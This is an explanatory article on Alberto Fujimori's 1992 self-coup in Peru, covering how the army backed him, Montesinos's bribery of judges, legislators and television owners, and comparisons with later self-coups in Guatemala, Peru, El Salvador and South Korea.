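# Fujimori's 1992 self-coup in Peru as a model for power grabs by sitting leaders

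## What did Fujimori do in April 1992, and why could he do it?

In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a leader already in office seizes power unlawfully, typically by shutting down the legislature or the courts. The best-known case took place in Peru on 5 April 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori, less than two years into his term, closed Congress, took control of the judiciary and began to rule by decree with the support of the armed forces.

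In a military coup, by contrast, officers remove the head of government and install one of their own or a civilian of their choosing. Peru had one in 1968, when General Juan Velasco Alvarado overthrew President Fernando Belaúnde and began twelve years of military rule. The leader of a self-coup already runs the ministries, the police and the budget, and formally commands the army, but the legislature and the courts can overrule him. To escape their control, he needs soldiers who will carry out an unlawful order against them and then ignore any orders they give in response.

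### An outsider without a majority

Fujimori, a former university rector with no previous political career, beat the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa in the presidential run-off of June 1990. But his new party, Cambio 90, held only 32 of the 180 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and 14 of the 62 in the Senate, according to El Venezolano News' *Autogolpe fallido de Castillo recuerda al Fujimorazo de hace 30 años*. His two predecessors, Belaúnde (in his second presidency, 1980–1985) and Alan García (1985–1990), had also relied heavily on decrees. Unlike Fujimori, they had congressional majorities, which they used to obtain decree powers and prolong states of emergency, according to Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*.

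Peru was in a desperate state. Consumer prices rose by about 7,650 per cent in 1990, and real wages had fallen to less than 40 per cent of their 1980 level. Fujimori adopted the harsh stabilization programme he had campaigned against, and inflation fell to 139 per cent in 1991. But the state was still fighting Shining Path (Sendero Luminoso), a Maoist guerrilla movement that had taken up arms in May 1980. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994) cites estimates that the group controlled between 25 and 40 per cent of the country. A Senate commission counted 3,180 political killings in 1991 and attributed 1,314 to Shining Path and 1,395 to the security forces.

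The president and Congress came to quarrel mainly over how much freedom to give those forces. In June 1991 Congress passed Law 25327, which let Fujimori legislate by decree for 150 days on pacification, employment and private investment. He issued a large batch of decrees just before the power lapsed on 17 November. Some widened the military's authority and placed armed peasant patrols under its command. Congress had 30 days to accept, amend or reject the decrees, and by early December it had passed a bill repealing or changing some of them.

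Sources differ on how many of Fujimori's laws Congress struck down. *Peru's Fujimori*, a May 1992 commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, says Congress overturned four pacification laws and modified twelve. Poder Judicial del Perú's *Cuestiones de Hecho*, the findings of fact from Fujimori's later criminal trial, lists six repealed decrees on counter-insurgency. The judges also found that the opposition was trying to agree on its own counter-insurgency policy. This weakens Fujimori's charge that Congress was merely obstructing him, since it had delegated the power to legislate to him and was now revising the results. The Monitor's commentator also suspected a more personal motive, because Congress was planning to investigate whether Fujimori's brother and sister-in-law had misused foreign donations meant for the poor.

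### The night of 5 April and the days after

Fujimori announced the coup on television on a Sunday night. He said he was temporarily dissolving Congress and reorganizing the judiciary, and he accused party leaders of blocking his economic measures and judges of corruption. He would call his new regime the Government of Emergency and National Reconstruction. *Peru* (2019), a retrospective by the state news agency Andina, lists three more bodies to be reorganized: the council that nominated judges, the public prosecutors and the Comptroller General's Office. La República's *Efemérides de hoy* (2018) adds the Tribunal of Constitutional Guarantees, Peru's constitutional court. Between them, these bodies could investigate a president, audit him or annul his acts.

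Tanks and soldiers took up positions in front of Congress and at the Palace of Justice, and troops occupied the public universities. Security forces tear-gassed a group of senators who tried to hold a session. The government at once began arresting congressional leaders, opposition politicians, union officials and former police chiefs. Senate president Felipe Osterling, who had called for civil disobedience, and Roberto Ramírez del Villar, president of the Chamber of Deputies, each spent 15 days under house arrest. Soldiers seized the journalist Gustavo Gorriti and tried to seize Alan García, who escaped and later found asylum in Colombia.

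Other soldiers went to the newsrooms at about half past ten that night and stayed for some forty hours. During that time the government forbade newspapers to print the word "coup". The military shut the radio station Antena 1 after it broadcast a call for civil disobedience, and briefly occupied the offices of *Caretas*, the country's most widely read political magazine. *La República* came out with blank pages in protest. The occupation silenced opponents while officers and officials were deciding whom to obey. On 6 April, with soldiers still in the newsrooms, the armed forces issued a statement supporting Fujimori and calling economic reform and the fight against drugs and corruption "imperative".

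Fujimori next moved against the courts. On 8 April he closed most judicial offices for ten working days, leaving only the criminal courts and the district attorney's offices open. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, soldiers blocked the doors when relatives and lawyers tried to file habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to rule on whether a detention is lawful, and officials refused to take the papers. The government then dismissed a number of judges and prosecutors.

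Decree Law 25418 gave the coup a legal form. It dissolved Congress, transferred legislative power to the executive and, in its last article, suspended any parts of the constitution that conflicted with it. Fujimori had no authority to issue such a law. Articles 188 and 211 of the 1979 constitution, as published by the Congress of Peru, allowed a president to make decrees with the force of law only on subjects and for a period that Congress had specified in advance. In June 1991 Congress had granted Fujimori this power for 150 days, which ran out more than four months before the coup.

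### What the constitution let a president dissolve

The 1979 constitution contained a power of dissolution, and Fujimori used its language. The Peruvian constitutional lawyer Cairo Roldán argues in *La disolución parlamentaria en el Perú* (2016) that Fujimori "closed" Congress but did not legally "dissolve" it, and the constitution's articles support this argument.

| Rule in the 1979 constitution | Position on 5 April 1992 |
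|---|---|
| The president may dissolve only the Chamber of Deputies, never the Senate (Articles 227 and 230) | Fujimori closed both chambers |
| The Chamber must first have censured, or refused its confidence to, three cabinets (Article 227) | It had brought down none; it had censured one minister, Enrique Ross Link of agriculture, in 1991 |
| The president may not dissolve the Chamber during a state of siege or emergency (Article 229) | Parts of the country were under emergency rule because of the war |
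| The decree must call elections for a new chamber within a fixed period (Article 228) | Fujimori called no such elections |

Article 228's deadline for new elections is three days in the text on the Congress's site and thirty in Cairo Roldán's quotation of it. Fujimori met neither deadline. If a president failed to call elections, the dissolved chamber automatically recovered its powers and the cabinet fell. A list in a later Congress of Peru report shows that Fujimori was on his third prime minister by April 1992. The Chamber had voted out none of the three, and only removals by such a vote counted toward the president's right to dissolve it.

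The constitution also treated the unlawful dissolution of Congress as one of the gravest breaches. Under Article 210, it was one of the few charges, along with treason, that a sitting president could face. Article 182 barred the armed forces from entering Congress without permission from its presiding officers.

The dissolution rule was questionable because deputies could avoid dissolution by censuring ministers one at a time and never bringing down a third cabinet. Cairo Roldán quotes two Peruvian scholars, Marcial Rubio and Enrique Bernales, who had called the formula imperfect as early as 1981. They argued that a breakdown between the branches should send the matter to the voters, however many cabinets had fallen. The commentator de Althaus adds that Congress could override a presidential veto with only half its members and could declare the presidency vacant by a simple majority, a step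 opposition legislators seriously considered. On paper, then, Congress could remove the president much more easily than he could send the deputies back to the voters. That helps explain why Fujimori might have wanted to be rid of the Chamber, but not why he closed the courts or sent soldiers into newsrooms.

### How the army came to back him

On the night of the coup, the armed forces had two conflicting constitutional duties. Poder Judicial del Perú's *Las Fuerzas Armadas y el Gobierno de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori*, a chapter of the trial judgment, starts from the principle that the president was their supreme commander while they remained subordinate to constitutional authority. An officer ordered to surround Congress could not both obey the president and uphold the constitution. Fujimori had spent almost two years making sure that officers would obey him.

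Fujimori's ties to the security services went back to his election campaign. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the outgoing president, García, was determined to keep Vargas Llosa out of office and had the National Intelligence Service (SIN) supply Fujimori with polling and advisers. After his victory, Fujimori lived in an army officers' club until the inauguration, then put military and intelligence men in charge of the ministries of justice, defence and the interior.

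The broker was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army captain. The army discharged him in 1976 after he was accused of selling military secrets to foreign powers, and he became a lawyer whose clients included drug traffickers. He reached Fujimori during the 1990 campaign, when the candidate faced allegations over property deals. The paperwork disappeared and the case ended. Fujimori made him a principal adviser and deputy director of the SIN, which Montesinos soon ran in practice. In the judgment's chapter on the intelligence service, Poder Judicial del Perú relates an account that he attached himself to people unprepared for their posts and worked out of public view.

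Montesinos also influenced who rose and fell in the military. Gorriti testified that the head of army intelligence, Colonel Córdova Rivera, lost his post on 28 July 1990, the day of Fujimori's inauguration, because he had circulated information about Montesinos's past. Historians generally credit Montesinos with a hand in the promotions and forced retirements that followed, which moved cooperative officers into the senior commands. The most important of them was General Nicolás de Bari Hermoza Ríos, who became commander of the army in December 1991, weeks after the clash over the security decrees, and led it on 5 April. A former congressman later filed a criminal complaint accusing Hermoza of rebellion for his part that night. Senior officers met to discuss the complaint, and in a transcript held by the online archive Japiqay, they describe the forces' participation as a conscious and considered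 decision. They were closing ranks against a prosecutor and may well have overstated their unanimity, but their account does not suggest that the coup took the army by surprise.

Patronage alone would probably not have been enough. Congress was holding up decrees that would have strengthened the armed forces, and many officers wanted to fight Shining Path without civilian supervision. Mauceri also describes an army in poor shape, divided over strategy, in which a general earned a quarter of what his Chilean counterpart did and the cocaine trade was a constant temptation. The newspaper *Expreso* carried an unconfirmed report that, shortly before the coup, a senior American diplomat had given Fujimori a list of 170 officers involved in trafficking. This led some observers to suspect that the army backed the coup to protect itself. The trial court found, without relying on that theory, that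 Fujimori had obtained the institutional backing of the armed forces.

In May 1992, the Monitor's commentator could not tell whether Fujimori was the coup's commander or its puppet. According to the Congress of Peru's *Informe de la Sub Comisión Investigadora*, Fujimori lived at army intelligence headquarters from April to November that year, citing his personal safety, but this did little to settle the question.

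### The president whom nobody obeyed

Congress could respond lawfully by declaring the presidency vacant for "moral incapacity" under Article 206, and under Article 208 the first vice president would then take over. The first vice president, Máximo San Román, was an engineer and businessman from Cusco who had run on Fujimori's ticket. He was in the Dominican Republic on 5 April and did not know of the plan. The second vice president, Carlos García, stood in until San Román returned, and on 21 April members of the closed Congress swore San Román in as president. Former president Belaúnde and most of his party recognized him. On the same day, Fujimori published a timetable for what he called a return to democracy.

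San Román had the stronger legal claim to the presidency but no means of enforcing it. The high command had declared for Fujimori more than two weeks earlier, so any officer who switched sides would have had to defy his own superiors for a man who commanded no troops. The courts that might have ruled between the two presidents were closed or being purged. Prime Minister Alfonso de los Heros and the minister of agriculture had resigned, but the rest of the cabinet stayed, and government agencies continued to follow Fujimori's orders. Early polls, taken while he controlled the news, showed that about seven in ten Peruvians supported him. A constitutional article entitled Congress to call on troops, but it relied on the president to provide them. Officers tried only once to reverse the coup by force, on 13 November under General Jaime Salinas Sedó, and they failed.

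### A plan from 1990 or a late decision?

People who have studied the coup disagree about when Fujimori decided on it. Gorriti, in an article published in English in Memory in Latin America's *Peru* (2012), holds that Montesinos had won Fujimori over by December 1990 and that the only real motive was to take power and never give it up, which would make the deadlock with Congress a pretext. Gorriti knew the intelligence world well and was also one of the coup's victims. Palmer, in *Perú 1992*, also concludes that Fujimori planned the coup carefully and weighed its drawbacks, though this planning could have started in 1990 or in the last weeks of 1991.

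In *Why the Self-Coup?*, the political scientist Charles Kenney (2024) concludes that the evidence cannot confirm that Fujimori and his adviser planned the self-coup from the start, rather than deciding on it in response to events. He does establish that a rational president in Fujimori's position in 1990 could have foreseen wanting to dissolve the Chamber of Deputies before 1995, and could have seen that the constitutional mechanism for doing so was useless. Kenney also finds that the conflict between the president and Congress drove both past their constitutional limits. His book on the subject, as quoted in a review reprinted by the bookseller Fishpond, gives a crucial role to "the president's lack of a legislative majority".

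Kenney's position fits the sequence of events better than Gorriti's. Fujimori asked Congress for decree powers in June 1991, used them before they expired and publicly urged legislators to be reasonable about the resulting decrees, which would be odd if he had already decided to close Congress. It is still possible that he had, since a rejected package of security laws was also the best grievance he could have offered the army. Most likely, Montesinos had the option ready early and Fujimori took it up after the clash of late 1991. Mauceri instead emphasizes the business and state elites around them, who had tolerated democracy through the 1980s because they thought they would lose more by abandoning it, and who changed their minds as the state broke down.

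A military coup plan published by the Peruvian press in July 1993 complicates the argument. Officers reportedly began drafting the plan, now usually called Plan Verde, in 1989, while García was still president. It combined a new counter-insurgency strategy with free-market economics, autocratic rule and measures to control the population, including slowing its growth. In a later report, the Congress of Peru asserted that the officers behind the plan made a pact with the newly elected and politically weak Fujimori, with Montesinos as go-between, and that Fujimori's government carried out the main parts of the plan.

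The evidence that such a plan existed is reasonably good. The political scientist Jo-Marie Burt treated the documents as genuine in a 1998 article and described a scheme for 15 to 20 years of military government. The evidence that the 5 April coup carried out the plan is much weaker, though popular accounts often repeat this as fact. It consists of testimony about a private understanding and the resemblance between the text and what Fujimori later did. The text reached the public fifteen months after the coup, and the resemblance has other explanations. International lenders were pressing for the same economic policies, and an army losing a guerrilla war would have wanted a freer hand with or without a plan. The officers Burt described also meant to govern Peru themselves, whereas in April 1992 the army left an elected civilian in the presidency.

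## How did the coup become eight years of rule?

Soldiers gave Fujimori control of Lima in a single night, but they could not restore his foreign credit or make his government lawful. By 1995 he had gained a new Congress, a new constitution and a second term, all by popular vote, and Montesinos was working to keep the new institutions from restraining him. Fujimori called the process democratic from the start, first citing opinion polls as evidence.

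### What Peruvians approved of

The Lima polling firm Apoyo ran the surveys that most later accounts use. Its first, published 48 hours after the coup, covered only Lima and found 71 per cent in favour of dissolving Congress and 89 per cent in favour of restructuring the judiciary, according to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022). In a national survey dated 11 April, 80 per cent approved of closing Congress. Pérez Crespo (2010), in *Democracia autoritaria*, adds that 79 per cent of respondents nationwide approved of Fujimori as head of state, with 82 per cent in Lima and 88 per cent in the southern city of Arequipa. His rating in Lima had been 53 per cent in March. In Lima, 60 per cent disagreed with the opposition's decision to proclaim San Román president as the constitutional alternative.

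The pollster Torres (2012), in *Popularidad del autogolpe*, explains that people approved because they thought the measure was temporary and expected prompt elections for a constituent assembly. A poll from late April supports him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* reports that 90 per cent favoured a return to constitutional rule. If the samples were comparable, at least 70 per cent of Peruvians wanted both this Congress gone and constitutional government back. Another Lima pollster, Manuel Torrado, however, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's Fujimori Confounds Expectations by Retaining Popular Support After Coup* that for people facing poverty and unemployment "the Constitution, freedom, and democracy are irrelevant", which is hard to reconcile with 90 per cent wanting constitutional rule back.

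Apoyo's earliest poll is limited because it covered only Lima and was taken while the government still controlled the news. The national survey partly addresses the first problem, since support was also high outside Lima. It is less reliable for the countryside. About two-thirds of Peruvians lived in zones under emergency rule, where people were unlikely to answer a stranger's questions frankly.

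However, fear of the troops does not explain the figures well, since 33 per cent of respondents in Lima were willing to call the break with the constitution dictatorial, while 51 per cent called it democratic. In December 1991, months before the coup, 67 per cent had already said that Congress and the courts were doing badly against the insurgency. Support also fell when the government failed to improve security. After Shining Path stepped up its bombing of Lima, backing for the coup dropped from 71.7 per cent in April to 40.9 per cent in June (figures cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada). Support for Fujimori himself held up better, at about 60 per cent in late June (Balbi 1992, *Perú. El golpe y los problemas de la transición a la democracia*).

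The polls are therefore good evidence that most Peruvians, at least in the cities, wanted that Congress closed, but not that they consented to what followed. Fujimori had promised not to use the coup to arrange his re-election, so respondents in April 1992 had no reason to think they were endorsing a president who would stay until 2000.

### Foreign pressure and a new assembly

The coup had few defenders abroad. US President George H. W. Bush telephoned Fujimori and told him that Peru had to return to democracy. The Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body of the Americas, condemned the coup and threatened economic sanctions. According to Balbi, foreign governments and lenders suspended everything except humanitarian aid until Peru elected a constituent assembly. The suspension hurt Fujimori because his economic programme depended on renewed foreign lending, and Peru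 had already paid more than 700 million dollars to the International Monetary Fund and other creditors in the hope of getting it.

Fujimori gave way in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Fujimori to Put His Plans Before Voters* (1992) reported that on 12 April he promised a plebiscite on the coup within six months and said he would stay in office until July 1995. His 21 April timetable, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Given 12-Month Plan for Democracy*, added a vote on constitutional changes, but a "national dialogue" rather than an elected body would draft them. On 18 May, at an OAS meeting in the Bahamas, he agreed to let voters choose an assembly to rewrite the constitution. In early June he announced that the assembly would have 80 members and legislate until a regular congress replaced it the following year. Three weeks later he moved the election to 22 November and extended the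 assembly's term to the end of his own in 1995.

Writers on the period disagree about how much this pressure achieved. Balbi thought it was the only reason Fujimori was likely to hold the election. The political scientists Manuel Meléndez-Sánchez and Steven Levitsky, in Good Authority's *El Salvador's president launched a 'self-coup'*, argue instead that the international community acquiesced. They write that Washington valued Fujimori's economic reforms and his help in the war on drugs, and that within weeks the United States and the OAS chose not to use their considerable leverage. These accounts can both be right, because foreign governments obtained an election but did not insist on the return of the Congress elected in 1990. Conaghan (2005), in *The Permanent Coup*, is more critical, arguing that the OAS let Fujimori direct his own transition, mostly unmonitored, and so left a man who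 despised institutions to rebuild them.

### The autumn of 1992

Fujimori's position improved abruptly on 12 September, when police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder and leader of Shining Path, in a house in Lima. Security forces later captured thousands of his followers.

Two months later a group of officers tried to undo the coup. They and Salinas Sedó, a retired general, planned to arrest Fujimori, Hermoza and Montesinos at dawn on 13 November and hand the presidency to San Román. They relied on the right of insurrection in the 1979 constitution. The government learned of the plan the day before. Fujimori took refuge in the Japanese embassy and ordered the arrest of about 25 officers without a warrant. Some of them were tortured in custody.

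The plot was real, although opposition politicians suspected that the government had invented it to discredit them before the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LIMA : Controversial Election* (1992). The officers later defended the plot as an attempt to restore constitutional rule, and a 2001 law returned them to active service. Fujimori's claim that they meant to kill him is more doubtful. A military court convicted them of rebellion and attempted murder in March 1993, but its judges belonged to the armed forces, whose chief the plotters had planned to arrest.

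The election for the new assembly, the Democratic Constituent Congress (CCD), took place on 22 November. Fujimori's alliance won 44 of the 80 seats with 49.3 per cent of the valid vote, and no other party won more than eight. APRA, Alan García's party and the second largest in the old Chamber of Deputies, boycotted the vote. Almost a quarter of those who turned out cast blank or spoiled ballots, so about 38 per cent of those who turned out and 27 per cent of registered voters chose Fujimori's alliance. This was a much weaker mandate than the April surveys had suggested, but it gave the alliance a majority in the assembly that would write the constitution.

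### The constitution of 1993

The new constitution removed the most direct obstacle to Fujimori staying in power by allowing a president one immediate re-election. The 1979 constitution had required presidents to sit out a term before running again. The new one also replaced the two chambers with a single Congress of 120 members, abolishing the Senate, whose approval Fujimori had needed for senior appointments before the coup. A president could now dissolve Congress after it had brought down two cabinets instead of three. The new constitution also extended the death penalty to terrorism.

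Voters approved Fujimori's constitution on 31 October 1993 by only about 52 per cent to 48. Fujimori himself was more popular, with an approval rating that remained above 60 per cent through mid-1993, according to Mauceri. Conaghan writes that throughout Fujimori's presidency, polls often showed wide disapproval of his policies on the military, human rights and the law even when his general rating was high. Fujimori and Montesinos studied these polls closely and publicized the favourable ones.

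### Did the coup rescue the country?

In April 1995 Fujimori won a second term with 64 per cent of the vote, and his supporters won an absolute majority in Congress. Mauceri, in *Return of the caudillo*, attributes the victory largely to the end of hyperinflation and the steep fall in political violence. Fujimori's supporters credit both to the coup. Fujimori told the Los Angeles Times in *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993) that he had done what was needed to keep Peru from collapsing, and that Boris Yeltsin would manage Russia better if he could shut its Congress too. Annual inflation did fall, to about 10 per cent by 1995, and the economy grew by an average of 4 per cent a year from 1991 to 2000, after shrinking over the previous decade.

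The dates do not fit this defence well. Torres points out that Fujimori defeated hyperinflation with the support of the Congress elected in 1990, and most of the fall in inflation came before the coup. Guzmán's capture did follow the coup, but Torres credits a covert police operation in which Montesinos had no part. The unit responsible had been working on the case since March 1990, before Fujimori took office.

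His supporters have a better argument about what happened to guerrillas after their arrest. In May 1992 Fujimori decreed life sentences for leaders of subversive movements and trials before judges whose identities were secret. The old Congress, which had cut back his security decrees in 1991, might well have refused to pass these measures. But the decree also allowed the police to hold suspects incommunicado for up to fifteen days. Nor did it reduce the violence at first. The Senate commission that had counted the killings of 1991 recorded 413 killings that May, the most in any month since June 1989. The violence receded only after the police broke Shining Path's leadership.

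Meléndez-Sánchez and Levitsky find little evidence that autocracies do better than democracies at producing growth or fighting corruption, and at best mixed evidence that they do better on crime and inflation. Torres notes that corruption, the reason Peruvians most often give for closing a Congress, grew enormously after Fujimori closed theirs. He also reports a 2012 survey in which 47 per cent of Peruvians thought the coup had been necessary, but only 37 per cent said they would approve of it if they were back in 1992.

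### Buying a third term

The 1993 constitution limited a president to two consecutive terms, which should have ended Fujimori's rule in 2000. In 1996 his majority in Congress passed a law of "authentic interpretation", which held that his 1990 term did not count because he had won it under the old constitution. When three members of the Constitutional Tribunal moved to strike the law down, Congress dismissed them.

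Fujimori still had to win an election as his popularity declined, and Montesinos set out to secure the victory. The best account of his methods is *How to Subvert Democracy*, by the economists McMillan and Zoido (2004). It covers the bribery in unusual detail because Montesinos kept receipts, written contracts and videotapes. The tapes gave him proof of each recipient's guilt and made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him. McMillan and Zoido used transcripts of 66 of Montesinos's meetings, bribe receipts from a Peruvian journalist, congressional investigations and the testimony of former subordinates, some of whom testified in exchange for shorter sentences. They also interviewed officials, journalists and the two chief prosecutors. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000.

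| Recipients | Individual payments | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mostly $5,000–10,000 a month for senior judges, two or three times their salaries | $250,000, partly a guess because records are missing |
| Politicians | Mostly $5,000–20,000 a month; one legislator received $50,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $1.5 million a month for Channel 4, the most watched; about $500,000 each for Channels 2 and 5 | Over $3 million |

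Montesinos usually paid by the month, so that a recipient who broke the bargain would lose future income. His contract with Channel 2 barred the channel from broadcasting anything about candidates or politics without his written approval. He paid tabloid newspapers by the piece, and one received $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline.

He combined the payments with surveillance and blackmail. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies and watched live video from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His agents filmed visitors to a brothel, and he reportedly used such tapes against military officers.

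Television owners who refused Montesinos's money risked losing their stations. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down $19 million for control of his news programmes. In 1997 his channel reported on torture inside the SIN and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which television owners were legally required to hold, and a cooperative judge gave the station to minority shareholders. The case provoked demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos generally preferred to pay owners.

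### Which check mattered most?

McMillan and Zoido use the bribes Montesinos paid to measure how much each check on the government mattered to him. By that measure, television mattered far more than Congress or the courts. They argue that he needed only a majority of legislators or judges, so he could replace any one of them with another who would take a bribe. With television, he had to buy every widely watched channel, because a single one could expose him. In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, and Montesinos bought 17 of the other 69 legislators. He paid twelve to change sides, two more than he needed for a majority, and five to stay in their parties as informants.

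Their other reason is that television can help citizens act together. Citizens can force out a government that breaks the rules if enough of them join in, but each will hesitate unless he expects others to do the same. People learn from television what the government has done, and they know that everyone else has heard it too. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is defined the same way for the judges. They propose that controlling the judges added to the value of controlling the media but was worth nothing without it: V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

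The prices alone do not prove that television mattered more than the courts. Television owners were richer than judges, so they may have been able to hold out for more money even if their channels were no more important. On the owners' wealth, McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt.

A larger problem is that the figures begin six years after the coup, when the other checks were already weak. In the first weeks after 5 April, Fujimori dismissed 13 of the 28 Supreme Court judges and at least 134 others. By 1997, 73 per cent of the judiciary held provisional posts from which the government could remove them, which surely reduced the bribes needed to win over a judge. The figures include few bribes to the army because Montesinos controlled it through promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the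 military academy. The study is strong evidence that television was the most dangerous check left in 1998, but not that it would have stopped Fujimori in 1992, when he prevailed because officers obeyed him.

### The fall and the trials

Fujimori won his third term in May 2000 in an election widely regarded as rigged. On 14 September opposition legislators showed reporters a videotape taken from Montesinos's office by his bookkeeper. The tape showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, a congressman elected for an opposition party, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Canal N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bought, broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The channels on Montesinos's payroll then showed it as well.

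McMillan and Zoido do not attribute Fujimori's fall to the tape alone. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived the release of equally damaging recordings the same year. In Peru, growth had slowed to an average of 1.2 per cent since 1998, and people were already protesting in the streets over the fraudulent election. On 19 November Fujimori sent his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. Congress rejected it and declared the presidency vacant for moral incapacity, a measure that the Congress he closed had tried without success in 1992.

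Prosecutors charged about 1,600 people connected with Montesinos's network and estimated that the government had stolen some $600 million. Venezuela returned Montesinos to Peru in 2001, and Peruvian courts convicted him in a series of trials. In November 2007 a court sentenced Juan Briones, the interior minister during the coup, to ten years for rebellion and kidnapping. It gave several other former ministers suspended sentences for their part in the coup.

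Japan refused to extradite Fujimori, but in 2005 he flew to Chile, which sent him back to Peru two years later. In April 2009 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced him to 25 years for two massacres by an army death squad and for two kidnappings. One of the massacres took place in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in November 1991, and Congress had set up a commission to investigate it before he closed the legislature. Other courts convicted him of paying Montesinos $15 million in public money and of bribing legislators and journalists. Chile had not extradited him for the coup itself, so he was not convicted of it. The conviction most closely related to the coup was for the kidnapping of the journalist Gustavo Gorriti.

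Fujimori never apologized for the coup. "It was worth it," he wrote from prison on its anniversary in 2017. He left prison in December 2023 and died in September 2024. In June 2026 Peruvians narrowly elected his daughter Keiko president on her fourth attempt, as McClintock (2026) recounts in *Why Peruvians Distrust Their Democracy*.

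## Do other self-coups follow the Peruvian pattern?

In *Self-Coups* (1998), the political scientist Maxwell Cameron compared Fujimori's seizure of power with President Jorge Serrano's attempt to do the same in Guatemala in 1993 and President Boris Yeltsin's crackdown on the Russian parliament that year. Cameron defined an autogolpe narrowly, as a president shutting down the legislature and the courts, setting the constitution aside and governing by decree until voters have elected a new legislature and granted him wider powers in a referendum. This definition closely matches events in Peru from April 1992 to October 1993, so only cases much like Peru's qualify.

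Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, called Fujimori's coup a "template" for Yeltsin and Serrano. This could mean that other leaders copied Fujimori, or that their attempts could be expected to turn out as his did. Serrano did copy him, but lost office in about a week.

### Guatemala, 1993

On 25 May 1993, Serrano shut down Congress and the Supreme Court, suspended civil liberties and sought a referendum on the constitution, according to a study Rachel Schwartz wrote three decades later. He promised to restore constitutional rule within 60 days. *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala*, a 1993 Christian Science Monitor editorial, said he had followed Fujimori's example.

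The Constitutional Court, which Serrano had also tried to suspend, ruled against him. It then ordered the ministers of the interior and defence to help publish the decision and told Serrano to stop violating the constitution. On 31 May the defence minister announced that Serrano had stepped down in accordance with the ruling. Vice President Gustavo Espina claimed the presidency, and the defence minister backed him at once, according to the magazine Envío. But Espina had initially supported the self-coup, and an alliance of business leaders, unions and grassroots groups opposed him. On 5 June Congress reconvened on the Constitutional Court's order and elected Ramiro de León Carpio to finish Serrano's term.

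Observers disagree about who deserves credit for defeating Serrano's 1993 self-coup in Guatemala. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, an account by constitutional lawyers, says the court could enforce its ruling because of strong public opposition to Serrano and the backing of the army and business. *The Coup Was Military, After All* (1993), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the army was carrying out its own coup in stages. In both accounts, the court needed the army's support. In Peru a year earlier, San Román had a strong legal claim to the presidency but lacked that support.

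Cameron took up the contrast in a companion article, *Latin-American Autogolpes* (1998). Both presidents were outsiders elected in 1990 who governed in a personal and dictatorial style, faced opposition to austerity, and were on bad terms with the legislature and the courts. He argued that these similarities could not explain why one succeeded and the other went into exile, and attributed the difference to how threatened people felt. Peru had Shining Path, whereas Guatemala's rebels were all but defeated, and this affected public opinion, the unity of the armed forces and the strength of the foreign reaction. Cameron added that the Peruvian authorities deliberately exaggerated the danger.

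His explanation is plausible, but with only two countries to compare, almost any other difference between them could explain the outcomes equally well. Fujimori had spent nearly two years putting cooperative officers in command, and his soldiers kept petitioners out of the courts. Serrano left in place a court able to issue orders and a defence minister willing to act on them.

### Lima, Seoul and San Salvador

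Three more recent cases offer a further check, though they differ from Peru's in form as well as in outcome.

| Case | Army | Public | Legislature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | Backed Fujimori and surrounded Congress | 71% in Lima approved of closing Congress | Members swore in a rival president after 16 days | Fujimori ruled until 2000 |
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Helped remove Serrano within a week | Strong opposition | Reconvened on 5 June and chose a successor | Constitutional Court ruled against Serrano, who went into exile |
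| El Salvador, May 2021 | Not needed for the vote | Polls put the president's approval above 90% | Removed the judges itself | Loyalists replaced the top court and attorney general by the next morning |
| Peru, December 2022 | Refused to support Castillo | 44% agreed with dissolving Congress, 53% disagreed | Removed him the same day | Constitutional Court rejected the dissolution; police arrested Castillo |
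| South Korea, December 2024 | Sent troops, who did not prevent the vote | 85% disapproved | Voted within hours to end martial law | Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Yoon's impeachment in April 2025 |

Pedro Castillo, elected president of Peru in 2021, followed Fujimori's example most closely. On 7 December 2022, as Congress prepared to vote on removing him, he announced that he was dissolving it. He also declared a curfew and an emergency government and called for an assembly to write a new constitution. Ministers resigned, the armed forces refused to support him, and Congress swore in Vice President Dina Boluarte in his place the same day.

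The army's refusal explains Castillo's quick collapse better than public opinion does. The 44 per cent who agreed with him were far fewer than Fujimori's supporters in 1992, but still a sizeable group, and he had lost before pollsters could count them. An earlier dissolution suggests why the army refused. In September 2019 President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress on the ground that it had, in effect, denied his government confidence for a second time. Congress declared him suspended and named Vice President Mercedes Aráoz as interim president, much as the 1992 Congress had done with San Román. The heads of the armed forces visited Vizcarra and recognized him as president. In January 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled the dissolution lawful, and voters elected a new Congress.

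Castillo also claimed that Congress had twice denied his government confidence, but the Constitutional Court held that only Congress could decide whether it had done so. Officers could side with Vizcarra without plainly breaking the law, but they would have had to break it to side with Castillo. Their predecessors did break the law to side with Fujimori in 1992, when he was offering them security powers that Congress had tried to take back.

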